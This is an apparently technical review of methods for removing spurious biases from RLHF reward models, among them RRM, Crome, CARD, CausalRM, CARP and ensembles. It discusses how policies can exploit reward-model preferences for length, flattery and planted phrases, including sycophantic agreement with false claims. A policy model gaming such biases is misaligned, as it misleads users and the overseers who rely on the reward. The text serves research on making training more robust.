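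Liu's team also tested an artificial bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses. They then added the same phrase at random to candidate answers and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM's picks contained the phrase less often than the ordinary model's. RRM's correction did not require anyone to identify the phrase beforehand, so this is a fair test of a bias-agnostic correction, though on an easy bias.

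### Flattery, and length on the right topic

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and an annotator prefers the reply "You're right, it's Sydney" to a polite correction. Under the egg prompt, that reply is irrelevant and ties with other irrelevant replies. Under its own prompt, it beats the answers about eggs and bonds. Only the original pair compares it with the correction under the Sydney prompt, and the label on that pair rewards agreement.

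The causal diagram leads to the same result. An artifact depends only on the responses, but agreement also depends on what the user said, so it belongs to the contextual signal that RRM is meant to preserve. RRM should therefore leave this kind of sycophancy largely untouched. This is an inference from the method's design, because Liu's experiments on artifacts cover only length and the planted phrase. The new pairs should, however, weaken a preference for praise that would suit any prompt, such as "What a brilliant question". The phrase "Yes, you are right.", which Li and colleagues planted in their tests of DIR, could also be attached to any prompt.

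A similar gap exists for length. A reward model could give irrelevant responses 0 points and relevant ones 10, plus 0.54 for the longer of two relevant responses. It would agree with every label RRM adds and still have the full length bias on the pairs that matter in practice. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their data removes the artifact's influence on the label, but the proof doesn't exclude this case, because length that affects the reward only for relevant responses is part of the contextual signal. RRM's much shorter answers suggest that real reward models don't learn this exception, but the labels don't prevent it.

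### Crome: rewriting answers along a rubric

RRM's new pairs teach the reward model that relevance matters, but they don't show which of two relevant answers is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds this information. Crome is based on the premise that good qualities are few enough to list, whereas spurious attributes are numerous and mostly unknown.

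For each prompt and its two answers, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) writes a rubric of five qualities. It then rewrites the answers one quality at a time, making the rejected answer better or the chosen answer worse. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the version intended to be better is labeled as preferred.

In one example, the prompt is a request for a table with two causes of global warming, and the rubric lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To reduce accuracy, Gemini replaces the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they "make the sky brighter". To reduce clarity, it leaves out the explanation of how these gases warm the planet. The second edit also shortens the answer, so training on this pair alone could make the reward model favor longer answers.

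Crome handles such side effects with ties much like RRM's. It puts two answers, either originals or rewrites, under an unrelated prompt and labels them equal. With Δ for the difference between their scores, each tie adds

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

to the Bradley-Terry loss. This term is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal. (The printed loss has an extra minus sign that would reward unequal scores, but the text makes the aim clear.) Srivastava and colleagues explain that the ties teach the reward model to reward bullet points only if the answer's content is relevant. This is very close to the exception in the length example, and it would leave a preference for bullet points among relevant answers.

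### What Crome assumes about the rubric writer

Crome doesn't need anyone to name a bias, but it relies on a language model to list everything that makes an answer good. If the list omits a real quality, the reward model learns nothing about it from the rewrites. If the list includes a spurious attribute, Crome trains the reward model to value it. The global-warming rubric includes format, which is reasonable because the user asked for a table. But if Gemini also listed headings as a sign of quality in answers to simple questions, it would add headings to the "improved" versions, and the reward model would be trained to prefer them.

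The same dependence gives Crome a way to deal with sycophancy that RRM lacks. A rubric for the Sydney prompt would probably include accuracy, and a more accurate version of the flattering reply would correct the user. The resulting pair would rank the correction above the flattery under the right prompt. This too is an inference, and it fails if the rubric writer also tends to agree with users.

Srivastava's group also proves that, in a simplified model, the error in the learned reward grows with the number of real qualities but only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing a quality leaves every spurious attribute unchanged. The clarity edit breaks this assumption, and the group introduced the ties because such edits change other attributes too.

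### Crome's results

The reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base model and both responses read together, average accuracy over three training runs was as follows:

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Chat Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
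| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Here RRM improved reasoning slightly and made safety worse, the reverse of Liu's results, so neither effect seems inherent to the method. Crome's lead over RRM comes almost entirely from safety and reasoning. On Chat Hard, where RRM made its largest gain in Liu's experiments, Crome scored lower than RRM in three of the six combinations of base model and reward-model type.

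reWordBench is the most relevant test for unnamed biases. It takes RewardBench pairs and alters them in ways that should not change which answer is better, for instance with typos, paraphrases, extra quotation marks or misleading code comments. Crome didn't train on any of these alterations, yet it beat the baselines on 21 of the 23 that Srivastava's group tested. However, it also started from a higher accuracy on unaltered text. Relative to RewardBench, accuracy fell by 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, so most of Crome's advantage on altered text is an advantage it had already. The alterations are also mostly noise, whereas a policy in training would look for attributes that raise its score.

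In best-of-N selection, Crome's advantage over RRM grew with the number of candidates. With four candidates, GPT-4 rated Crome's selection better in 28% of comparisons and RRM's better in 14%. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

The safety results are less reassuring than the benchmark accuracy. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, responses chosen from 32 candidates complied with 39.4% of harmful prompts when Crome did the scoring, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the ordinary reward model. With only two candidates, Crome's figure was 32.2%. Choosing from more candidates therefore increased compliance with harmful prompts under Crome, and the increase was slightly larger under the other two reward models. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 5.8% and 7.6% throughout.

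None of these tests involves training a policy. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also reports significant gains for policies trained with DPO.

### Which parts of Crome matter

Training on the quality edits alone produced the weakest Crome variant, so the ties contributed more here than in Liu's experiments. One likely reason is that Crome's edits create new accidental differences between the two answers in a pair, whereas RRM only reuses existing text.

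Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that keep the original prompt. The language model either paraphrases an answer or rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one in quality while keeping its style. Because the answers stay relevant to the prompt, these ties should be better at removing a preference for style among relevant answers. The quality-matched ties gave the best results on reWordBench, but the unrelated prompts did better on RewardBench. Srivastava's group chose the unrelated prompts, partly because the language model matched quality imperfectly.

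The Crome paper tested how much the method depends on the rubric writer by replacing Gemini with the smaller open model Gemma-3-27B-IT. Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. On Chat Hard, Crome fell below RRM. The paper presents the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the larger model's knowledge. That seems right, but at least half of the lead on each benchmark depended on the stronger rubric writer.

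### Targeted pairs for five biases

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) also used altered response pairs, targeting five named attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first measured how much reward models and people disagree about each.

For 100 questions per bias, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the attribute, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because other traces of GPT-4o's editing should appear in both. Three annotators judged each pair. The four reward models were all trained on Skywork's preference data. They and LLM judges disagreed with the majority of annotators in about 40% of cases.

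The training data partly explains why the reward models favor attributes such as lists and jargon. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other response had none. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the attributes had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

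To correct a bias, the team finds training pairs in which neither response has the attribute. GPT-4o adds it to the rejected response, and the reward model then trains on the original chosen response paired with the altered rejected one. Correcting each bias takes only 500 to 1,000 rewrites, and the reward model doesn't have to be retrained from scratch. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

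| Bias | Preference for the altered response | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. It also weakened the reward models' preference for long answers, but whether it increased their agreement with people is uncertain. For structure and sycophancy, the estimates suggest that the correction made the reward models worse, but with 100 questions per bias, the intervals also include improvements.

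Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before training, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and favored sycophantic answers less than people did. There was no excess to remove, but training on the new pairs still added a penalty, because the attribute appears only in the rejected response. This is a good reason to measure a bias before correcting it. The sycophancy test concerns opinions and an agreeable tone, so it doesn't show how the reward models would score responses to a user who is wrong about a fact.

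Average RewardBench scores hardly changed. The team then pooled 500 rewrites each for length, jargon and vagueness. The preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%. The preference for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. Disagreement with people fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, almost the same as with separate training, while the RewardBench score dropped by 0.9 points. DIR had lost much more of its effect when it corrected two biases together. As with DIR's combined version, no policy was trained with the resulting reward model.

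### Targeted pairs for length alone

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) use far more data on a single bias. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, from nearly the same collection that Liu's team used. GPT-4o-mini then produced about 945,000 rewrites. Half change the length but keep the content, for example by removing filler, and the rest change the content but keep the length, for example by replacing correct details.

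The first half diagnoses the bias. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but usually reverses its choice once the two have equal length, Kim's group concludes that length drove the original choice. They flagged 47% of the pairs this way. For a flagged pair, they train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also train it to prefer the original A to a version of the same length with worse content.

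The first of these labels is questionable because it comes from the reward model's own reversed preference, and no person checks whether B is better than the shortened A. If shortening removed something useful, or if the reward model scores content badly, the new label is wrong.

The benchmark results give some reason to worry about that. The table compares the original reward model, based on OpenLLaMA-3B, with the version fully retrained on the new pairs.

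| Test | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Arena pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench 2, average | 25.0% | 27.6% |

The retrained and original models both average close to chance on both versions of RewardBench, although Kim and colleagues describe the retrained model as more balanced across categories. The original model preferred long answers and showed little other ability on these tests. Retraining removed that preference and left accuracy near chance almost everywhere, including on ordinary chat, where the original had done well.

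The policies are therefore surprisingly good. After PPO, the length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 chat model was 37.2% with the retrained reward model and 19.0% with the original. The raw win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6% even though answers became 45% shorter. ODIN, rebuilt on the same base model, had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2%. Perhaps the retrained model is good at telling answers from damaged copies of themselves, a skill that helps in PPO but RewardBench doesn't measure. The experiment is still weak evidence that the correction preserves general ability, because the original reward model had so little of it.

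### Cost, coverage and the rewriting model

| Method | Rewrites by a language model | Training examples | What someone must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | None | 2.4 million, from 700,000 pairs | Nothing |
| Crome | About 600,000 | About 210,000, from 60,000 pairs | Nothing, but a language model writes a rubric |
| Five named biases | 500 to 1,000 per bias | Up to 1,000 per bias | Each bias, with rewriting instructions |
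| Length pairs | About 945,000 | 412,000 | Length |

RRM takes longer to train because its dataset more than triples, but it adds almost no other work. Crome requires about ten rewrites per original pair, and Srivastava and colleagues list the expense among its limitations. The gap is widest between the two length corrections, for which Kim's group generated over 900 times as many rewrites as Bharadwaj's. They used different base models and tests of length bias, so we can't tell from their results how much the extra data helped, but a developer who knows which bias to correct could reasonably start with a thousand rewrites.

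The general methods can correct for some attributes that nobody identified in advance, such as the planted phrase and the typos. RRM covers attributes that are visible without the prompt, and Crome also covers conflicts between a spurious attribute and a quality on the rubric. Vagueness is harder for both methods. A vague answer is on topic, so RRM's new pairs would usually favor it over the alternative, and Crome would correct the bias only if the rubric asked for specific detail. Bharadwaj's team wrote an instruction specifically for vagueness and got their largest improvement there.

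Every method except RRM also relies on a language model to change only one thing. Rewriting errors matter most if they always fall on the same side of the pair. Crome labels its rewrites as preferred when they improve an answer and as rejected when they damage it, so a reward model gains little by recognizing text that Gemini has edited. The rewritten response is always the rejected one in Bharadwaj's training pairs and in Kim's pairs with altered content. A reward model could lower its loss on these pairs by learning to penalize the rewriting model's phrasing, which would add a bias against that model's style while removing the targeted bias. Bharadwaj's test would not reveal this, because both responses in each test pair are GPT-4o rewrites and the penalty would cancel out.

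## Separating spurious factors when nobody has named them

RRM and Crome reduce some biases that nobody has named, but each relies on an assumption about what counts as a bias. RRM treats an attribute as spurious if it depends only on the responses, while Crome treats it as spurious if a language model leaves it off the rubric. Every method needs some such assumption, because preference pairs alone don't show which predictive attributes are good reasons for people's choices. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) work out which assumptions would be enough.

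### Why the text alone is not enough

Suppose that two hidden factors, quality q and length l, determine everything about a response, and that they are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Now define two other factors:

a = (q + l)/√2 and b = (q − l)/√2.

The factors a and b are also independent and normal with variance 1, and they determine the response just as completely, since q and l can be calculated from them. Responses alone give a program no basis for choosing one description over the other. If it uses a and b and bases the reward on a, the reward still depends on length.

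A factor is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. Ng and colleagues try to identify the factors unrelated to the bias as a group rather than one by one. They look for a representation that contains all of these factors and nothing else. It may mix or rescale the factors, as long as this is reversible. A reward model whose only input is this representation can't use the bias, because the representation doesn't contain it.

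### A theorem for a known bias

The first theorem assumes that hidden factors generate the text without losing information, and that the developer has a label S for the bias, such as the length of each response. Factors statistically independent of S count as bias-free, and all others as spurious. Bias-free factors may influence spurious ones, but not the reverse.

The theorem assumes that S takes at least two values and that any event involving the spurious factors, such as "the answer is long and correct", is more likely at one value of S than at another. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learned representation has the same distribution at every value of S but still depends on a spurious factor. Then some event in the representation involves that factor, and by assumption the event's probability changes with S. The representation's distribution must therefore change with S too, a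 contradiction.

Independence is a strict requirement. Hu and colleagues showed that longer answers tend to contain more information. Informativeness therefore depends statistically on length and counts as spurious, even though people have good reason to value it. Lamparth and colleagues also point to an overlap between length and sycophancy. In one dataset they analyzed, responses that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than others. In data like these, removing everything related to length would also remove information about agreement, whether or not the agreement was deserved. Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that exploits of length bias and of sycophancy occupy nearly the same regions of a reward model's representation space.

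### A theorem for an unknown bias

The second theorem replaces the label for the bias with rewards from several annotators. Annotator k gives each response the reward

R_k = w_k · z + noise,

where z lists the hidden factors and w_k holds the annotator's weight on each one. A weight of zero means that the annotator ignores the factor. Under the conditions below, the theorem recovers the group of factors that every annotator uses. A corollary adds that these are exactly the bias-free factors if every annotator uses all the bias-free factors and no spurious factor influences everyone.

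Suppose Anna rewards correctness and length, while Ben rewards correctness and flattery. Correctness is the only factor they share. If Ben also rewarded length, the shared group would contain correctness and length, and the theorem could recover the two only together. The rewards would look the same whether length was a bias both annotators shared or a real part of quality.

Anna and Ben are too few for the theorem, though. The table adds two more annotators and gives everyone's weights.

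| Annotator | Correctness | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| David | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

With only Anna and Ben, a model could explain every reward by giving them tastes with nothing in common. The theorem therefore requires as many linearly independent sets of weights as there are factors, which here means three, and Carla provides the third. Subtracting Anna's rewards from Carla's leaves only correctness and noise.

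But a model with three private tastes would also fit these three people, so their rewards alone don't show that subtraction is the right step. David's weights rule that model out. They equal Ben's plus Carla's minus Anna's, so the model would need three tastes to describe him, though he uses only two factors. The proof forbids this by limiting each annotator to the number of factors that person really uses, and it also limits the shared factors to their true number. A developer wouldn't know either limit in advance.

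These four people still don't meet every condition. Among annotators who use the same two factors, the chance of drawing someone with any exact ratio of weights, such as 2 to 1, has to be zero. No finite group can satisfy that, so strictly speaking, the guarantee applies only to an infinite population whose weights vary continuously. Responses also have to vary enough that, for example, correctness and length don't always rise together. The remaining condition, that the distribution of rewards determines its parameters, is mild and holds for normally distributed noise.

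Linearity is a more serious restriction. An annotator who likes longer answers only when they are correct doesn't fit the formula, because the value of length depends on correctness. The theorem also assumes a numerical reward from each annotator, whereas preference data usually record only which of two responses someone chose. Developers would have to extend the theorem to choices and would need data that show who made each one.

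Adding annotators also makes one of the corollary's two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. A larger group is more likely to include someone who doesn't care about length, which removes length from the shared factors, but also someone who doesn't check facts, which removes correctness. If shared working conditions push all annotators in the same direction, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests they can, the resulting bias looks like part of quality. Averaging several reward models has a similar weakness, because errors they all share don't cancel.

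### What Ng and colleagues tested

The practical method, CARD, follows the theorem for a known bias. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a short vector and learns to regenerate the text from it. CARD divides the vector into a bias-free part, z_C, and a spurious part, z_S. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + β · KL + λ · HSIC(z_C, S).

The KL term keeps the vectors close to an expected distribution, and only the spurious part of that distribution can depend on S. The last term uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures both linear and nonlinear statistical dependence, to push information about the bias out of z_C. A small network then learns to predict rewards from z_C with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

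Ng and colleagues used artificial data with known factors to check how well the true bias-free factors and the learned ones predicted each other. The average R² was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

The sycophancy experiment used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure. "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the preferred responses when the user was right and 20% of the rejected responses when the user was wrong. The test data varied these proportions, and the experiment recorded each reward model's lowest accuracy. In another experiment, positive shoe reviews in the training data always mentioned color and negative ones always mentioned size, so a reward model could learn to judge sentiment by topic.

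| Reward model | Lowest accuracy, sycophancy | Lowest accuracy, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD did best on both tests, but a further experiment on the reviews suggests that separating the factors wasn't the main reason for its higher accuracy. A reward model that used the autoencoder's whole vector, including the spurious part, reached 55% accuracy. Removing the spurious part added only five points, although it cut the average measure of topic bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

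In every CARD experiment, the developers supplied a label for the bias. No experiment used several annotators with different tastes, even on artificial data, so the result for unknown biases remains theoretical. CARD also has no results for length or for a policy trained against its rewards. Its encoder is BERT, which is much smaller than the models behind current reward models.

### Three practical definitions of a spurious factor

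Other methods use the same idea without requiring several annotators. They differ in what the developer has to supply, and therefore in what counts as spurious. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) penalizes any dependence of the reward on a chosen attribute. CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026), splits the reward model's representation into two parts. CARP, from *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026), checks how well a response reflects its prompt.

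| Method | What the developer supplies, besides preference pairs | What counts as spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty | The attribute's value for every response | The named attribute |
| CausalRM | Nothing | Information not needed to predict preferences |
| CARP | Several responses to each of many prompts | Information unrelated to the prompt |

### Equal reward distributions for a named attribute

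Wang and colleagues want a reward that would stay the same if only the spurious attribute changed. Testing this directly requires pairs of responses that differ only in that attribute, which are hard to obtain, so they instead enforce statistical independence between the reward and the attribute. Independence is necessary for the invariance they want, but not sufficient.

To enforce it, they sort responses into bins, for instance by length, and compare the distributions of rewards between every pair of bins. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the largest difference between two groups' averages over a whole class of functions of the reward. With a kernel k that measures how similar two rewards are, its square is

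average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b),

where a and a′ are random draws from one bin, and b and b′ from the other.

Suppose short responses receive rewards of 0 or 2 with equal probability and long ones always receive 1. Both groups average 1, so the correlation between reward and length is zero. But with the kernel exp(−(difference)²/2), the squared MMD between the two groups is 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355. A penalty on MMD therefore catches differences that ODIN's correlation term would miss.

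Wang's team tried two versions of the penalty. The unconditional version compares all responses in each bin, while the conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen ones, and rejected only with rejected. The difference matters in data like RLCD's, where the longer response is better in 63.1% of pairs. A reward model that gives every chosen response 1 and every rejected one 0 would average 0.631 on longer responses and 0.369 on shorter ones. The unconditional version penalizes that gap, but the conditional penalty is zero, because length makes no difference to the reward among chosen responses or among rejected ones.

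The sycophancy experiment again used "Yes, you are right.", which opened the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the rest. After PPO with Llama-3 8B, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The unconditional penalty probably reduced the phrase less because it would have to equalize rewards between responses with the phrase, most of which were chosen, and responses without it, most of which were rejected.

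This is one of the few debiasing experiments on sycophancy that train a policy, but it measures a verbal habit, the use of the phrase "Yes, you are right." The phrase is always true here because the user's suggested answer in the prompt template is always correct. The measure is also lenient, since a policy that used the phrase in 49 of 50 answers to a prompt would count as free of the habit on that prompt.

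To test for length bias, Wang and colleagues trained policies on the Alpaca data under many settings. At a given length, both versions of the penalty gave higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. When reward models ranked 50 responses to each prompt, a stronger MMD penalty moved shorter responses up the ranking. They interpret this as a reduction in bias, though a strong enough penalty could start to favor short answers.

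In their tests on film reviews that mentioned the concept in question, such as acting, the conditional penalty reduced the bias most but lowered average accuracy from 73.9% to 57.6%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 88.0% but removed less of the bias. On restaurant reviews, both penalties reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

According to the paper, its approach covers a broad spectrum of spurious correlations, but it is a named-attribute method because each correlation needs its own bins. To reduce demographic discrimination, for example, the researchers first grouped demographic terms into 60 categories.

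### CausalRM: two compartments and an adversary

CausalRM starts from the reward model's last activations, as InfoRM does, but compresses them into two noisy vectors instead of one. Yang and colleagues call them causal (128 numbers) and non-causal (512 numbers). Training combines four pressures:

1. The reward depends only on the causal vector, which has to predict people's choices.
2. A penalty limits how much information each vector holds about the response.
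3. A decoder has to reconstruct the original activations from both vectors together, so the network can't simply discard the non-causal one.
4. An adversary tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal vector. Its gradient is reversed before it reaches the rest of the network, which therefore learns to make the adversary fail.

The extra parts are small. Training a reward model for mathematics took 6.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for the standard version.

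It is less clear why this split should separate quality from bias. If annotators favor long answers, length predicts their choices, so the adversary creates pressure to remove it from the non-causal vector, where it would do no harm. The reward model can then either keep length in the causal vector or lose it altogether. The preference labels don't mark length as spurious, which is the same obstacle as in the example where Anna and Ben both reward length. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the two kinds of factor can be separated. They also derive their own identifiability result, under conditions on variability, invariance and sufficiency.

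Even so, CausalRM's results are good. On mathematics, the researchers grouped correct solutions by length and computed the average normalized reward in each group. The standard deviation across groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, although the last two were given length as the attribute to correct. Removing the adversary raised CausalRM's figure to 0.13, and using a single vector, as InfoRM does, raised it to 0.14. CausalRM's low variation doesn't seem to come from general insensitivity, since changing a solution's final answer changed its reward more than it changed the baselines' rewards.

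However, this test compares solutions to different problems, and harder problems often have longer solutions. A bias between answers to the same prompt could remain, as with Huang's calibration.

The test labeled as sycophancy used the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which Liu's team had also inserted in their tests of RRM. Yang's team added the phrase to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses. For testing, they added it to 30% of both chosen and rejected responses, so that it no longer predicted which response was chosen.

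| Reward model | Phrase named in advance | Accuracy, Anthropic test pairs | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| InfoRM | No | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| ODIN | Yes | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | Yes | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | No | 70.6% | 61.2% |

On the Anthropic pairs, CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate than when it was trained and tested without the phrase. The same gap was 4.0 points for InfoRM and 11.4 points for the standard reward model.

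This is surprising, because the phrase was an excellent predictor in training. If the insertions were independent, 68% of training pairs had it in exactly one response, and in 94% of those it was in the chosen one. By the earlier calculation for InfoRM, a compressed representation should keep a predictor that strong. The reversed gradient also reaches the underlying language model, so it may erase information about the phrase there before either vector can store it. That would fit the ablation, where removing the adversary lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, but the ablation doesn't show where the information went. The phrase is an opening that doesn't agree with anything the user said, so the test doesn't cover agreement with a false claim.

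CausalRM also has the fullest policy results of the three methods. After PPO on mathematics, its policy correctly answered 74.0% of problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model's policy and 72.5% for that of GoalRM, which trains the representation to distinguish good from bad partial answers. InfoRM's policy scored only 48.0%, largely because it stopped putting its final answer in the required format. In dialogue, with Qwen3-Max as the judge, CausalRM's policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the standard reward model's policy and lost 12.1%. Two other judges also preferred it. CausalRM was compared with ODIN and the MMD penalty only at the reward-model stage, so the results don't show whether its advantage over them would remain after policy training.

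### CARP: guessing the prompt from the response

CARP makes an assumption close to RRM's, that spurious attributes are independent of the prompt. If so, it should be possible to guess the prompt from a response that serves it well, and padding or flattery shouldn't make the prompt easier to guess.

Lu and colleagues collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, three of them from different language models. A sparse autoencoder turns each response into a list of active features, and a linear decoder uses that list to predict the prompt's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The four responses differ in length and tone but share a topic and a target embedding, so training the decoder favors the features they have in common. The squared error of the prediction is the response's Semantic Alignment Score, s, so a lower score means a better match.

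The reward model then trains with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)]).

If the chosen response matches the prompt better, the added term is negative, and the reward model must produce a larger reward difference to reach the same loss. The learned reward is approximately the ordinary reward minus k · s.

To test the decoder, Lu's team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 preferred responses, making half longer and half more sycophantic. The original got the better score in 87.7% of cases. Training on only one response per prompt lowered this to 79.3%, and using four times as many prompts raised it only to 83.3%, so training on several responses to the same prompt does seem to help. But every comparison was between an original and a rewrite, so the decoder may partly be reacting to any rewriting. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two rewrites.

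The decoder picked the chosen response over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers see this as evidence that the score adds information that preference labels lack. It also means that the score hardly helps to decide which of two natural answers is better, so any improvement has to come from discouraging shortcuts while the reward model learns quality from the labels.

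The length test on the finished reward model is better designed because it compares two rewrites with the same content, a lengthened version of a response and a version that GPT-4o-mini then shortened again. The ordinary reward model split these pairs roughly 25 to 75, while CARP split them 48 to 52, close to the even split expected if length had no effect. CARP also scored the lengthened version higher than one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

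The effect on selected answers was much smaller. With best-of-8 selection on AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the average answer shrank from 1,667 characters to 1,611. These experiments used Gemma-2-9B. Its RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above RRM's 85.9%. On the 2-billion-parameter version, RRM scored a point higher.

CARP lowered safety accuracy on both models, by 1.5 points on the larger one and 4.2 on the smaller. A refusal reflects a harmful request less closely than compliance does, so it gets a worse score. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the chosen response scores much worse than the rejected one. This affects about 7% of training pairs and only partly solves the problem.

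The independence assumption fails mildly for length, because people write longer answers to some prompts than to others, so length can help the decoder guess the prompt. It fails more seriously for sycophancy, as RRM's assumption does. The reply "You're right, it's Sydney" makes the user's prompt easy to guess, perhaps easier than a correction that names Canberra. The paper warns that the score may reward answers that are on topic but false. Its sycophancy result covers only a more flattering tone, and only in the decoder's choices. The rewrite tests of the finished reward model cover length and relevance.

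## Averaging several reward models

Unlike CARP, CausalRM and RRM, averaging an ensemble of separately trained reward models doesn't require a rule for telling quality from bias. If one model overrates a response because of a quirk in its own training, the others probably won't, so averaging should reduce the error. It doesn't remove a bias that all the models learned.

### Combining the scores

The simplest way to combine the scores of K reward models is to take their mean. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest of the K scores. Variance-penalized scoring uses

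mean of the scores − λ · variance of the scores,

so a response loses points when the models disagree about it. Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same prompt, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off-topic | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Good but padded | 1.5, 1.7, 1.3, 1.6, 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.49 |

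The off-topic answer has a higher mean score than the good one because the fifth model's error is still large after division by five. The good answer scores higher under the other two rules. All five models give the padded answer an extra half point for its length, and it wins under every rule.

Worst-case scoring also needs scores on a common scale. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by a different constant, so a model may give the lowest score only because its constant is lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero.

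### What averaging leaves in place

Write the score from model k as

r_k = q + s + u_k,

where q is the true reward, s is an error that all the models share, and u_k is model k's own error, independent of the rest. The mean of K scores is q + s + (u_1 + … + u_K)/K, and the variance of its error is

Var(s) + Var(u)/K.

Suppose each model's error has variance 1, of which 0.4 is shared by all the models and 0.6 is independent. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.406. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this limit as an effective ensemble size, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between two models' errors. Here ρ is 0.4, so five models are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and the effective size stays below 2.5 however many models are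 averaged.

The other scoring rules don't correct for s either. A shared error raises all K scores equally, so it raises the lowest score by the same amount and leaves the variance of the scores unchanged. The expected variance among the five scores is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 whether the shared error has a variance of 0.4 or 40.

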